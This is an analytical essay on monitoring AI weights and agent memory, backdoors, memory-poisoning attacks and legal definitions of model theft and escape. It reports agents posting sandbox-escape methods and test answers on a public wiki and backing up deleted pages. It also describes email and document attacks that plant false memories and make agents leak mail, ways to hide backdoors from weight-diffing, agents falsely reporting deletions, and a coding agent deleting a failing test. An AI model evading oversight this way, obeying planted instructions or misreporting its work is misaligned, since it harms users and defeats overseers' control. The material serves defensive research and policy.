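In September it emerged that agents had also been leaving notes where OpenAI couldn't erase them. Reuters reported that outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. The messages included test answers and ways to get around sandbox restrictions. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, agents made backup copies, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

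About half the usernames suggested a connection with OpenAI. Usernames are weak evidence, but CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. A spokesperson said that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and so would not have belonged in a report on it. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki for weeks.

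The wiki makes it harder to be sure what the July agents knew. Agents regained internet access early on 8 July, about 16 hours before the first new messages in Artifactory, and some wiki pages were still online when the researchers found them in late August. A July agent could therefore have read old notes there after OpenAI erased its own copies. OpenAI's timeline also mentions messages on a second Artifactory instance in June, and the company hasn't explained what happened to them. Nobody has published evidence that the July agents read either source.

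Public notes could also reach later models more slowly, through training data. AI companies collect text from the web for training, so a model might learn from a page that one agent wrote for another without ever visiting the site. There is no evidence yet that this has happened with DseWiki, but deleting a page after a company had collected it would not remove what a model had learned from it.

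## How can changes to weights and memory be monitored?

If a model is never supposed to change, a company can use a hash to check that its weights haven't been altered. A hash function such as SHA-256 reads the whole file and returns 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The company records the hash on release day and recomputes it whenever it checks a server. At two gigabytes a second, this takes about 17 minutes for a model the size of Kimi K2.5.

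Comparing hashes works when the files should never change. But Cursor's loop would produce a new hash with every checkpoint, and the purchasing agent's memory would produce one with every note. A hash also doesn't show how much changed, since correcting one price alters it as completely as an intruder replacing the whole file. The owner of a system that keeps learning therefore needs a record of each permitted change.

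### A signed chain of updates

For weights, such a record could work as follows.

1. The training system writes down the hash of the parent checkpoint, the hashes of the training data and code, who is responsible, what the update is meant to do, and the hash of the new checkpoint.
2. It signs this record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly this text.
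3. It adds the record to a log in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. Altering an old entry would break every later link.
4. A separate team tests the new checkpoint and signs an approval or a rejection.
5. The inference servers load only checkpoints with both signatures. If a problem appears later, they go back to the last good version.

The log also lists the models derived from a checkpoint. OpenAI needed that information in July, when it had to stop both the model behind the Hugging Face attack and those derived from it.

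A valid signature shows that a change came from someone who held the signing key, but not that the change is safe. Cursor would have signed the update that taught Composer to make broken tool calls on purpose, because Cursor's own training produced it. If an attacker slips bad examples into the training data, an honest company will sign the resulting update too. Protection against harmful updates therefore depends mostly on tests, and their results go out of date.

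### When safety tests expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Evaluators approve CodeBot after finding that it refuses to write malware. CodeBot then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users respond to refusals by saying they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. Complying usually satisfies users, so training gradually makes CodeBot refuse less, without anyone attacking it. It might also become more careful in conversations that look like safety tests than in ordinary use. After six months, the evaluators' report no longer describes the model in use.

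The Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would trigger a new evaluation once a model differed too much from the tested version. Developers would also log what the model learned from users and separate the parts that implement safety from the parts that learn. Regulators would monitor the system continuously instead of approving it once. The Initiative accepts that none of these ideas is fully developed.

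A limit on how far a model's weights may drift requires a measure of distance. The number of changed weights is a poor measure because it doesn't reliably track changes in behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason with most of its weights unchanged, and re-encoding weights to hinder a thief changes many of them without affecting the model's behaviour.

Measuring behaviour is better, but the result depends on which version the company uses for comparison. Suppose a model refuses 98% of 1,000 harmful test requests, and an update every five hours lowers the true rate by 0.05 percentage points. The test's sampling error is about 0.4 points, so comparing each checkpoint with its parent would miss the decline, even though the rate would fall to about 91% within a month. Comparing each checkpoint with the version that evaluators originally approved would reveal the decline in a little over a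 week, when it reached two points.

One drawback of constant testing is that a model that learns from its conversations may also learn from the tests. In the longer term, the Initiative hopes to look inside the model after every batch of updates and check that the mechanisms behind refusal are still there, which it compares to checking that a car's brakes are still connected. Current methods for finding such mechanisms mostly assume that the model doesn't change.

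Safety test results can go out of date when only an agent's memory changes. The Initiative deliberately leaves memory out of its argument, since looking something up doesn't change the weights. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measures how often attacks succeed before and after agents build up experience in an external memory, with the model fixed throughout. Its household agents practised on harmless tasks before facing harmful instructions, and the paper treats the results as a degradation of safety. A survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), also treats adaptation itself as a source of safety changes. A test report on the purchasing agent should therefore name the checkpoint and the memory snapshot that the testers used. Memory is also the more pressing half of the problem, because agents already rewrite their notes every day, whereas in January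 the Initiative thought continual learning at scale was still fairly distant for leading models.

### Comparing two checkpoints

Ordinary tests detect only the changes that somebody thought to test for. Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find what changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that model diffing could have caught the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering before its release, though nobody tried this at the time.

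Most of the recent results concern backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret phrase in the prompt, the trigger, switches on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares three ways of finding one. The first subtracts the old weights from the new and picks out the main directions in which the update changed each layer's output. The second runs the old and new models on ordinary text and subtracts their internal activations. The third compares the probabilities the two models give to the next word. The researchers turned each difference into a ranked list of words, using a "lens" to translate the internal numbers. If someone has secretly trained a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

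The best method compared weights and read the difference through an improved lens. In 11 of 12 settings, its top ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour. However, all the models came from one base model with 4 billion weights. The researchers also knew which word to look for, while a real auditor would have to notice it in a long list.

An attacker could also hide from each method. Training a model to behave exactly like its parent on ordinary prompts hid the backdoor from the activation and output comparisons. Shuffling the units inside a layer, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's behaviour, hid it from the weight comparison. A company that re-encodes its weights to protect them from thieves would similarly interfere with its own auditors' comparisons, unless it undid the re-encoding before each one.

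Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained clean models on the same prompts with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the clean models. One method ranked the trigger phrase just as highly in a model whose training data merely contained it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a related difficulty in showing that fine-tuning caused a feature found in the new model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reliably found the internal directions responsible for narrower changes, such as implanted false facts, across ten test models of 1 to 9 billion weights.

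An auditor also has to know which changes the company wanted. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a language model reviewed a one-page, script-generated summary of the weight difference, along with a brief on the update's purpose. The backdoored models wrote code that sent its web requests to the wrong address. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief said that the new address was intended, the reviewing model flagged only one of the 47. A signed chain that records each update's purpose would supply this brief.

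However, the method missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address, and all 48 in LoRA adapters. The reviewing model caught 41 of those 48 when Bulut gave it a comparison of the two models' outputs instead. The main tests used a model with 270 million weights and an attacker who did not know about the method. In a small trial on a model with a billion weights, the method flagged all nine backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones.

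These comparisons depend on keeping the parent checkpoint. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor that uses weight differences to recognise suspicious prompts. It detected the backdoors in five test models perfectly. Without the parent's weights to subtract, it was still perfect on two of the models but did no better than chance on another. Methods that run the model can also detect backdoored models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites one that found 36 of 41 with no false alarms.

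### Backdoors that survive further learning

A model can keep a backdoor as it learns other things. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) found that three older kinds of backdoor faded after two or three new tasks, and then designed backdoors that lasted.

Guo and colleagues began by measuring which parts of a network change least during later training. In one image classifier, 200 neurons that mattered for the first task changed by an average of 0.05 during four later tasks, while 200 random neurons changed by 0.36. Different tasks used mostly different neurons, so later training had little effect on the neurons used for earlier tasks. The researchers put their backdoors in the stable parts. One version requires control over the training of a single task, and the other requires only a subtle change to the code that calculates the training error.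 Both had consistently high success rates across different continual-learning methods and evaded two published defences, SentiNet and I-BAU.

The networks were small and mostly classified images, so the backdoors might not last in a large language model. But the experiments are a good reason not to rely on time to remove a backdoor. A developer's efforts to stop a model forgetting may even help preserve one. A signed chain would not by itself reveal the attack through the training code. The log would contain the hash of the altered code, which would help investigators afterwards, but somebody would still have to read the code to notice the change.

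### Changing a memory with one email

An outsider can alter an agent's memory without access to its training. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemGhost, an attack that uses a single email. The agent reads the email while checking the inbox, saves a false fact or preference from it, and doesn't tell the user. In a later session, it acts on what it saved. The attacker practises on a similar agent beforehand and never sees how the target responds.

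When agents checked email in the background, all three stages of the attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on the OpenClaw agent with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on a Claude agent with Sonnet 4.6. A filter that inspected incoming emails missed 92% of the attacks. A monitor that reviewed everything the agent did missed 93% on OpenClaw and 40% on the Claude agent. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside material still saved the false memory 49% of the time.

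Zhang and colleagues found it more effective to add a sentence to the user's request telling the agent to report what it had checked and done.

| Agent and model | Full success, ordinary request | Full success when the user asks for a report | False memory saved despite the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 1.8% | 67.9% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 51.8% | 3.6% | 87.5% |
| Claude agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2% | 23.2% | 33.9% |
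| Claude agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 19.6% | 94.6% |

The request mostly exposed the attack without preventing it, so the user would still have to find the false note and delete it. The request also helps less when the agent works in the background and nobody reads its replies. Memory can become contaminated without an attacker, too. *PerMIT* (2026) cites work in which one user's information contaminated another's results through a shared memory.

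### A test that found nothing

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, May 2026, corrected in October) shows how easily a test of memory attacks can give false reassurance. The attacker plants a document that looks like a compliance rule and tells agents to copy outgoing emails to an outside "auditor". An agent saves the rule in one session and may obey it in another. In the first test, 21 leading models leaked nothing in 210 runs, but the document store was empty, so there was no rule for them to find. With the document in place, 7 of 29 models leaked in at least nine runs out of ten, and 11 more leaked in some runs.

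Two other problems with the tests made models look safer than they were. An earlier version of the study had a bug that saved only the rule's name, and GPT-5.1 leaked in none of ten runs. Without the bug, it leaked in all ten. GPT-5.4 didn't leak in any of the 40 runs where the user asked it only to draft an email, but it leaked in all 20 runs where the user supplied the content and asked it to send the message.

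Leong tested six defences on nine open-weight models with simulated tools. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 88.6% of runs. Two filters that checked the user's request made no difference, because the harmful text came from a document. Two filters that checked retrieved documents classified the text as harmless, although three stronger models classified it correctly in a separate test. Adding security rules to the prompt reduced the success rate to 77.8%, but the entire reduction came from one model whose results Leong could not reliably reproduce.

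Removing the tool for recalling memories stopped the attack on eight of the nine models. But in further tests, three other models got around this by finding the original document again, one of them in 39 of 40 runs. The defence also removes much of the benefit of having a memory, and Leong did not measure how much it hurt performance on tasks that depend on memory.

These failures fit Chu's (2026) general argument, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. Chu reviewed 116 papers in April and found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions. Zhang and colleagues' test set has since filled part of that gap.

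### Who may write, and where a note came from

Write permissions limit who can change which parts of a memory. The purchasing agent could record delivery dates by itself but would need a person's approval to change a supplier's bank details. It probably shouldn't be able to edit its own operating instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave live agents that ability, along with email and unrestricted control of a virtual computer. Over two weeks, twenty researchers produced at least ten significant security breaches.

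Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) directly compare permissions in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey from June. They tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an agent that turns its experience into new skills by itself. When Hermes saved its own skills without review, all 40 left something harmful in its stored state. A security scanner that checked the same material blocked one of the 40. OpenClaw put every proposed skill in a queue for a person to approve, and none of the 40 got through.

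In that last result, the queue held the attacks back until a person decided whether to approve them, and a busy person might approve some. One of the harmful skills looked like an ordinary tool for validating access tokens, but it sent each token to an outside address. The queue is still the best of the three arrangements because it gives someone a chance to refuse.

Provenance is a record of where a note came from. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that stores each note with its writer, a hash of its source, the earlier notes it drew on, and a signature. An append-only log holds the hashes of all notes. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a web page with a false account number, summarises it, and later uses the summary to pay a bill. The signature on the summary is valid because the agent wrote it. But the summary's recorded ancestry leads back to the web page, so the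 system refuses the payment while still letting the agent use the summary for harmless questions.

In a test with scripted attacks, signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack, while signatures combined with ancestry tracking stopped all three. In a small live trial, an unprotected agent acted on planted instructions in 5 of 20 attempts, and no attempts succeeded with MemLineage. MemLineage adds less than a millisecond per operation.

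Deciding how much one note influenced another is harder. MemLineage gives each link a strength and ignores links below a threshold. In one of Ouyang and Hou's examples, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker than the one before. The fifth link's strength is then 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3, MemLineage would stop tracing the influence there. With a lower threshold it would continue, but it would probably also label more harmless notes as untrusted.

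Version history complements provenance by keeping the old text whenever a note changes. A reviewer can read just the day's changes and restore any line the agent shouldn't have altered. Version history works well for readable files, but less well for memories the agent has compressed or stored as numbers.

A summary may leave out the sentence that would have made a reviewer suspicious, but compression can also destroy an attack. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found that agents saved harmful text in 98% of attempts on average, and the only two designs below 100% were those that rewrote material before saving it. A reviewer can't read an embedding without the accompanying text. A memory module like the one in Google's Titans design may have no text at all, so the owner has to test how the system behaves. *DoppelVet* (2026) proposes checking agents by comparison, using a method that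 doesn't depend on how they represent memory.

### Deleting a note and unlearning a lesson

The owner of a retrieval store can delete a harmful document from it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a lesson from the weights to brain surgery, and says that nobody knows how to do it reliably. Lin and colleagues likewise describe changes to text as reversible and changes to weights as impossible to roll back precisely.

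A company with a saved checkpoint can restore it exactly, but it can't easily remove one lesson and keep everything the model learned afterwards. Suppose the company discovers after update 100 that update 40 contained poisoned data. Returning to update 39 discards 61 updates. To recover the good ones, the company has to repeat the training without the poisoned examples, so it needs to have kept the rest of the data. Storing every change to a trillion-weight model as a 21-gigabyte patch would take about 100 gigabytes a day, which is affordable.

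Deleting a note is easier, but the owner still has to find every copy and can't rely on the agent's report that it is gone. Shapira and colleagues saw agents report that they had deleted confidential information when it was still accessible. In one case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its local email account and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone. A separate program should search for the deleted text afterwards, though it may miss a paraphrase.

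### False alarms, cost and privacy

When most updates are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Bulut's reviewer caught 85% of backdoored updates and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean ones. If one update in 1,000 contained a backdoor, the reviewer would raise about 26 false alarms for every backdoor it caught. With an update every five hours, there would be a false alarm every nine or ten days. A security team could investigate that many, but automatically stopping every flagged update would be more disruptive.

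Reading memory changes by hand takes more time. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens of notes a day produces roughly 7,500 words, or half an hour's reading. A firm with 100 agents would need several people reading full time. It makes more sense to check sensitive changes, such as new payment details, and sample the rest. Bulut's method compares each update with 22 to 30 clean ones trained for the purpose. Training them takes little compute for a tiny model but would take a great deal for one with a trillion weights. A company might use its own earlier updates instead, if it trusts them.

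Good records can also invade people's privacy. A log of what a model learned from its users may contain their conversations, and a memory's log may preserve a note that somebody asked the company to delete. MemLineage's log contains hashes instead of the notes, and marks deleted entries. A hash of something short, such as a phone number, is easy to reverse by trying every possibility. MemLineage adds 16 random bytes to each entry, which prevents this if the company deletes those bytes along with the note. For weights, the conflict between keeping records and protecting privacy is harder to avoid, because a company that deletes a user's training data can no longer repeat the original training run exactly.

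Saving less information helps. OpenClaw removes passwords and personal details before storing a memory, while the version of Hermes that Lin and colleagues tested kept raw conversations. In one case, a user confided that work was stressful, and Hermes turned this into a permanent skill that looked for signs of the user's psychological state.

### Alteration and copying

Copying a file to steal it doesn't change the original, so its hash still matches, its signature is still valid, and a comparison with the parent shows nothing new. Ouyang and Hou explicitly treat the leaking of memories as a separate problem.

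| Control | Detects alteration? | Detects copying? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Any change to the file | No |
| Signed updates | Changes by anyone without a key | No |
| Checkpoint comparison | Some harmful changes, even signed ones | No |
| Memory provenance | Notes that come from untrusted sources | No |
| Log of who read a file | No | Copies made through the normal route |
| Egress limits with alarms | No | Large transfers |
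| Watermarks | No | Only after somebody finds the copy |
| Decoy records | No | Only if the thief uses them |

A decoy could be an invented supplier in the purchasing agent's notes, with an email address that nobody has a reason to use. A message to that address would suggest that someone had read the notes. Decoys suit memory better than egress limits do, because the notes are small enough to be copied out without exceeding a limit. But the agent must know to ignore the decoy, and a thief who copies the whole memory may find that instruction too.

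Attackers sometimes alter a system as the first step in copying from it. Leong's attacker changes the agent's memory so that the agent will later send out documents by itself, so checking new memories could stop the theft before it begins. But if an intruder copies the folder directly from an employee's laptop, there is no new memory to check. A log of reads might record this, but the agent reads the same folder all day, so one more read would be easy to miss.

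## Which definitions of theft and escape still work?

Suppose the purchasing firm does notice an extra read and finds that an intruder has copied the agent's folder. The firm could call this theft of an AI system, a data breach or a minor nuisance, and its choice affects whom it must tell and how soon.

Definitions of theft and escape come in three kinds. Under an object definition, theft or escape has occurred if anyone has copied a particular thing, usually the weights. Under a capability definition, it has occurred if someone can now reproduce what the system does. Under a control definition, it has occurred if the owner can no longer stop or correct the system.

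### Copying something on a list

An object definition needs a list of protected things and a boundary around them. Theft has happened if someone without permission holds a copy of a listed thing outside the boundary. Escape has happened if the model moved the copy there by itself. RAND's account of theft and Leike's account of escape both list only the weights.

Comparing hashes works best for a complete old checkpoint. Investigators who find a file on a criminal's server can check its hash against the company's records and know within the hour whether it matches. Nobody has to prove that the thief can run the model.

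Defining theft as copying the model's file works less well once the copy is incomplete or altered. A compressed copy has a different hash but may still answer questions well. Setting a minimum share of the file doesn't help either. Half the layers of a fixed model are useless to a thief, even though they take up a terabyte. But a thief who already has yesterday's checkpoint may need only a 21-gigabyte patch, about 1% of the full file, to get today's.

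If the list also included adapters, memory files, skills and credentials, the definition would cover the purchasing agent's folder. But people routinely copy such files for good reasons, so the definition would depend mostly on who had permission, and several parties may have a claim to the same notes. No list would cover an agent that leaves instructions in a shared folder for a later run, because nothing crosses the boundary.

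### What the taker can now do

Under a capability definition, theft has happened if what somebody took lets them do most of what the owner's system does, and they couldn't do it before. Lyu and colleagues measure the share of a stronger agent's advantage that a weaker one recovers, and a share of at least 50%, for example, could count as theft. The definition would then cover compressed copies, patchworks of several checkpoints and small patches, because the format of what was taken doesn't matter. It would also exclude fragments that are no use to anyone.

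Lyu and colleagues' results show what is wrong with this definition. Copying the skill files alone gave their weak Qwen agent only 16% of the GPT-5.5 agent's advantage, while watching one paid run and rewriting the skills gave it 87%. The definition therefore counts the customer who watched and learned as a thief, but not the person who copied the files. Lowering the threshold to 15% would count both as thieves, and raising it to 90% would count neither. No threshold would count only the person who copied the files, because copying gave the agent less of the advantage.

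The obvious fix is for the definition to also require certain means, such as breaking in or deceiving someone. We can then use the capability measure to judge how serious a theft was, for which it works fairly well, rather than to decide whether one occurred.

Even as a measure of seriousness, it gives odd results. The same folder helps a rival with a good model more than one without, so two intruders who copy identical files count as doing different amounts of harm. The result also changes whenever a better free model comes out, because the thief could then have done more without stealing. The comparison therefore needs a fixed date. The measure also leaves out a supplier's confidential discount, which wouldn't raise anyone's test score but may be the most damaging information in the folder.

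### What the owner can still stop

A control definition suits escape better than theft. A system has escaped if it is running, or can start again, and its owner can't stop, restrict or correct it after finding out. This covers an agent that has moved its harness and notes to a rented server, even though the weights never left the provider. It also covers a public model that has taken over the agent's notes.

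In the first of those cases, the purchasing firm has lost control but the model's provider hasn't, because the provider can close the account. A rule that mentions only "control" leaves it unclear who has to report, so the rule has to specify whose control matters.

It is harder to decide whether control requires knowing what a system is doing. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point during the attack on Hugging Face, but it didn't know that they were attacking anyone. If control means only the ability to stop a system, OpenAI never lost it. If control also requires knowing what the system is doing, then a coding agent that quietly deletes a failing test has escaped. A reasonable compromise is to count an owner as in control if it would notice and stop an unauthorised run within a set time, such as 24 hours. But an owner with a 10% chance of noticing each day would miss a 24-hour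 limit nine times out of ten, whether or not any agent had tried to escape.

Control is also hard to verify. An owner can run a drill by withdrawing every credential, stopping every known machine and looking for activity that continues. This might reveal a hidden harness that still calls the owner's model. It would not reveal a copy running on a public model in another country, so finding nothing is weak evidence that no copy exists. A definition based on control also needs a condition about permission, because Moonshot deliberately gave up control of Kimi K3.1 Pro when it published the weights.

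### California and New York

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it results in death or bodily injury
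- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

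The law therefore uses an object definition and a control definition, each of which requires that at least one person be killed or injured. The threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion applies only to catastrophic risks. If a foreign intelligence service copied every weight of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the incident to California unless somebody got hurt or the theft led to a catastrophe of that kind. A fall in the developer's share price wouldn't count towards the $1 billion, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Only the deception clause applies before any harm has occurred.

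The object definition covers access and tampering as well as copying, but only for weights. A weight is "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training". An adapter probably qualifies, because training sets its numbers and the software adds them to the model's own. The purchasing agent's notes, its skills and the embeddings in its retrieval store don't qualify. If a company later trained the lessons from those notes into the model, the definition would then cover those lessons.

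A second duty has no injury requirement. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law doesn't define "unreleased". It most likely means weights the developer hasn't published, including those of a model that customers can use only through the company's service. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight.

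The New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) shows that New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same words, but the act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours from when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, developers must disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

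New York's governor signed an earlier version in December 2025 and the amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The earlier text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), defined incidents much more broadly, including theft or "escape of the model weights", "unauthorized use of a frontier model", and a model acting by itself without a user's request. An incident could count even if nobody was hurt, as long as it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent running on a stolen account might have met that definition but almost certainly doesn't meet the current one.

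Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first to require independent safety audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law's definition of an incident again covers weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control and deception.

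### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the code's security rules, defines what can be taken more broadly than any of the other texts. It defines exfiltration, by the model itself or by an outsider, as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage.

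Developers who sign the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of this kind, within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if no one died or was injured. The code doesn't define "associated assets". Adapters and patches surely count, and a harness that the developer keeps with the model might. A customer's notes on its suppliers fit the term poorly, since they are hardly assets "of a model" and the chapter applies to models, not to the systems built around them. Developers must still consider those systems when they assess risks.

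The code also defines loss of control, as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is close to Leike's idea and covers correcting a model as well as stopping it. However, it describes a risk that developers must assess in advance, and losing control does not by itself trigger a reporting deadline.

A quiet theft may not have to be reported at all, despite the five-day deadline. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists death and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't mention stolen weights, and the code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*,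 considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report even in this case.

The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented incidents at AI labs as the first real test of those powers. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act.

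The code exempts a developer from its security rules for a model once a more capable one is free to download. This could happen within a few months of the model's release, going by Raschka's measure of the gap between open and closed models. The exemption makes sense if a thief wants general ability, because the thief could download something better. It makes much less sense for an old model that has learned customers' private records.

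### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, which they revise often. The 2025 versions mainly cover how well the company must protect a model, and contain little about what counts as theft or escape.

Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to make the weights harder to steal, partly by limiting how fast data can leave. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security once a model reaches a "High" level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also bases security against weight exfiltration on what a model can do. It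 separately covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, change or shut them down.

All three therefore use capability to decide how carefully to guard the weights, which avoids most of the problems with defining theft by capability. The protections apply even if no harm has occurred. But these security standards still focus on the weights and would normally not cover a customer's memory files.

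The companies' wording now has more force because the state laws require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. New York will be able to fine those that don't. If a company added memory stores and skills to its list of protected assets, it would be legally obliged to protect them, so its lawyers may well advise against adding them.

### Trade secrets, hacking and personal data

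Trade-secret law protects information in almost any form. The repealed version of RAISE contains a typical definition of a trade secret, close to the one in US federal law. Information qualifies if it has economic value because others don't know it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Weights, patches, skills and notes on suppliers' discounts could all qualify, whether or not anyone is hurt.

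A capability definition needs a condition on how the capability was acquired, and the law also provides one. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 doesn't count reverse engineering or independent discovery as improper means. That rule would probably protect the customer described by Lyu and colleagues, who worked out the missing steps by watching a run, though the service's contract might still forbid doing so. It would not protect someone who broke into a server and copied the skill files.

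A trade-secret claim is weakest on secrecy. If an agent gives its skills to any customer who asks, a court may decide that the developer didn't make reasonable efforts to keep them secret. The owner also has to discover the theft and sue, since trade-secret law doesn't generally require anyone to report it to a safety authority.

Computer-crime law depends even less on what the thief took. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. An intruder who copies two megabytes of notes may be as guilty as one who copies two terabytes of weights. But the law requires a person with intent, so prosecutors may have no one to charge if an agent moves itself to a rented server and nobody told it to.

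Data-protection law has the lowest threshold for reporting a stolen memory. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, unauthorised access to personal data is a breach. The organisation responsible for the data must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the purchasing firm is in the EU and its agent's stolen notes mention that the head of purchasing is on sick leave, the firm probably has to report the theft. By contrast, if spies stole a frontier model from a developer in California and nobody was injured, SB 53 would not require the developer to file an incident report.

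### Five cases

The table covers cases where the model is large enough for the laws to apply, nobody has died or been injured, and damage is below $1 billion. An outsider breaks in in the first three cases, and an agent acts without anyone telling it to in the last two. The entries for laws and codes are interpretations of the texts, because there are no rulings on cases like these.

| Definition or rule | Old checkpoint copied | Weight update copied | Memory and skills copied | Harness running on stolen access | Notes left for later runs |
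|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object: weights | Yes | Probably | No | No | No |
| Capability | Yes, unless a free model is as good | If the thief has the base model | Depends on the thief's model | Yes, while the account works | No |
| Control | Yes, if someone can run it | If the thief has the base model | If another model uses them | Lost by the firm, kept by the provider | Not lost, if the owner can delete them |
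| California and New York: incident report | No | No | No | Only for serious deception of the developer | Only for serious deception of the developer |
| California and New York: published framework | Yes, if unreleased | Probably | No | Probably not | Yes, if the developer uses the model internally |
| EU code: five-day report | Yes | Yes | Unclear | If the breach is serious | Probably not |
| Company frameworks, 2025 versions | Yes | Probably | No | As a misalignment risk, if at all | As a misalignment risk, if at all |
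| Trade-secret law | Yes | Yes | Yes, for anything kept secret | Only if a person is behind it | No |
| Computer-crime law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if a person is behind it | Only if a person is behind it |
| EU data-protection law | If the weights reveal personal data | If the update reveals personal data | Yes, for personal data | Yes, for personal data in the notes | Only if they expose personal data |

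An object definition of theft still works if it lists every stored part on which the system's ability or someone's privacy depends, and if it counts copying as theft only when the copier lacks permission. Investigators can check what was copied and whether the copier had permission without testing what the thief can do. A capability score can then help decide how serious the theft was and how urgently to respond.

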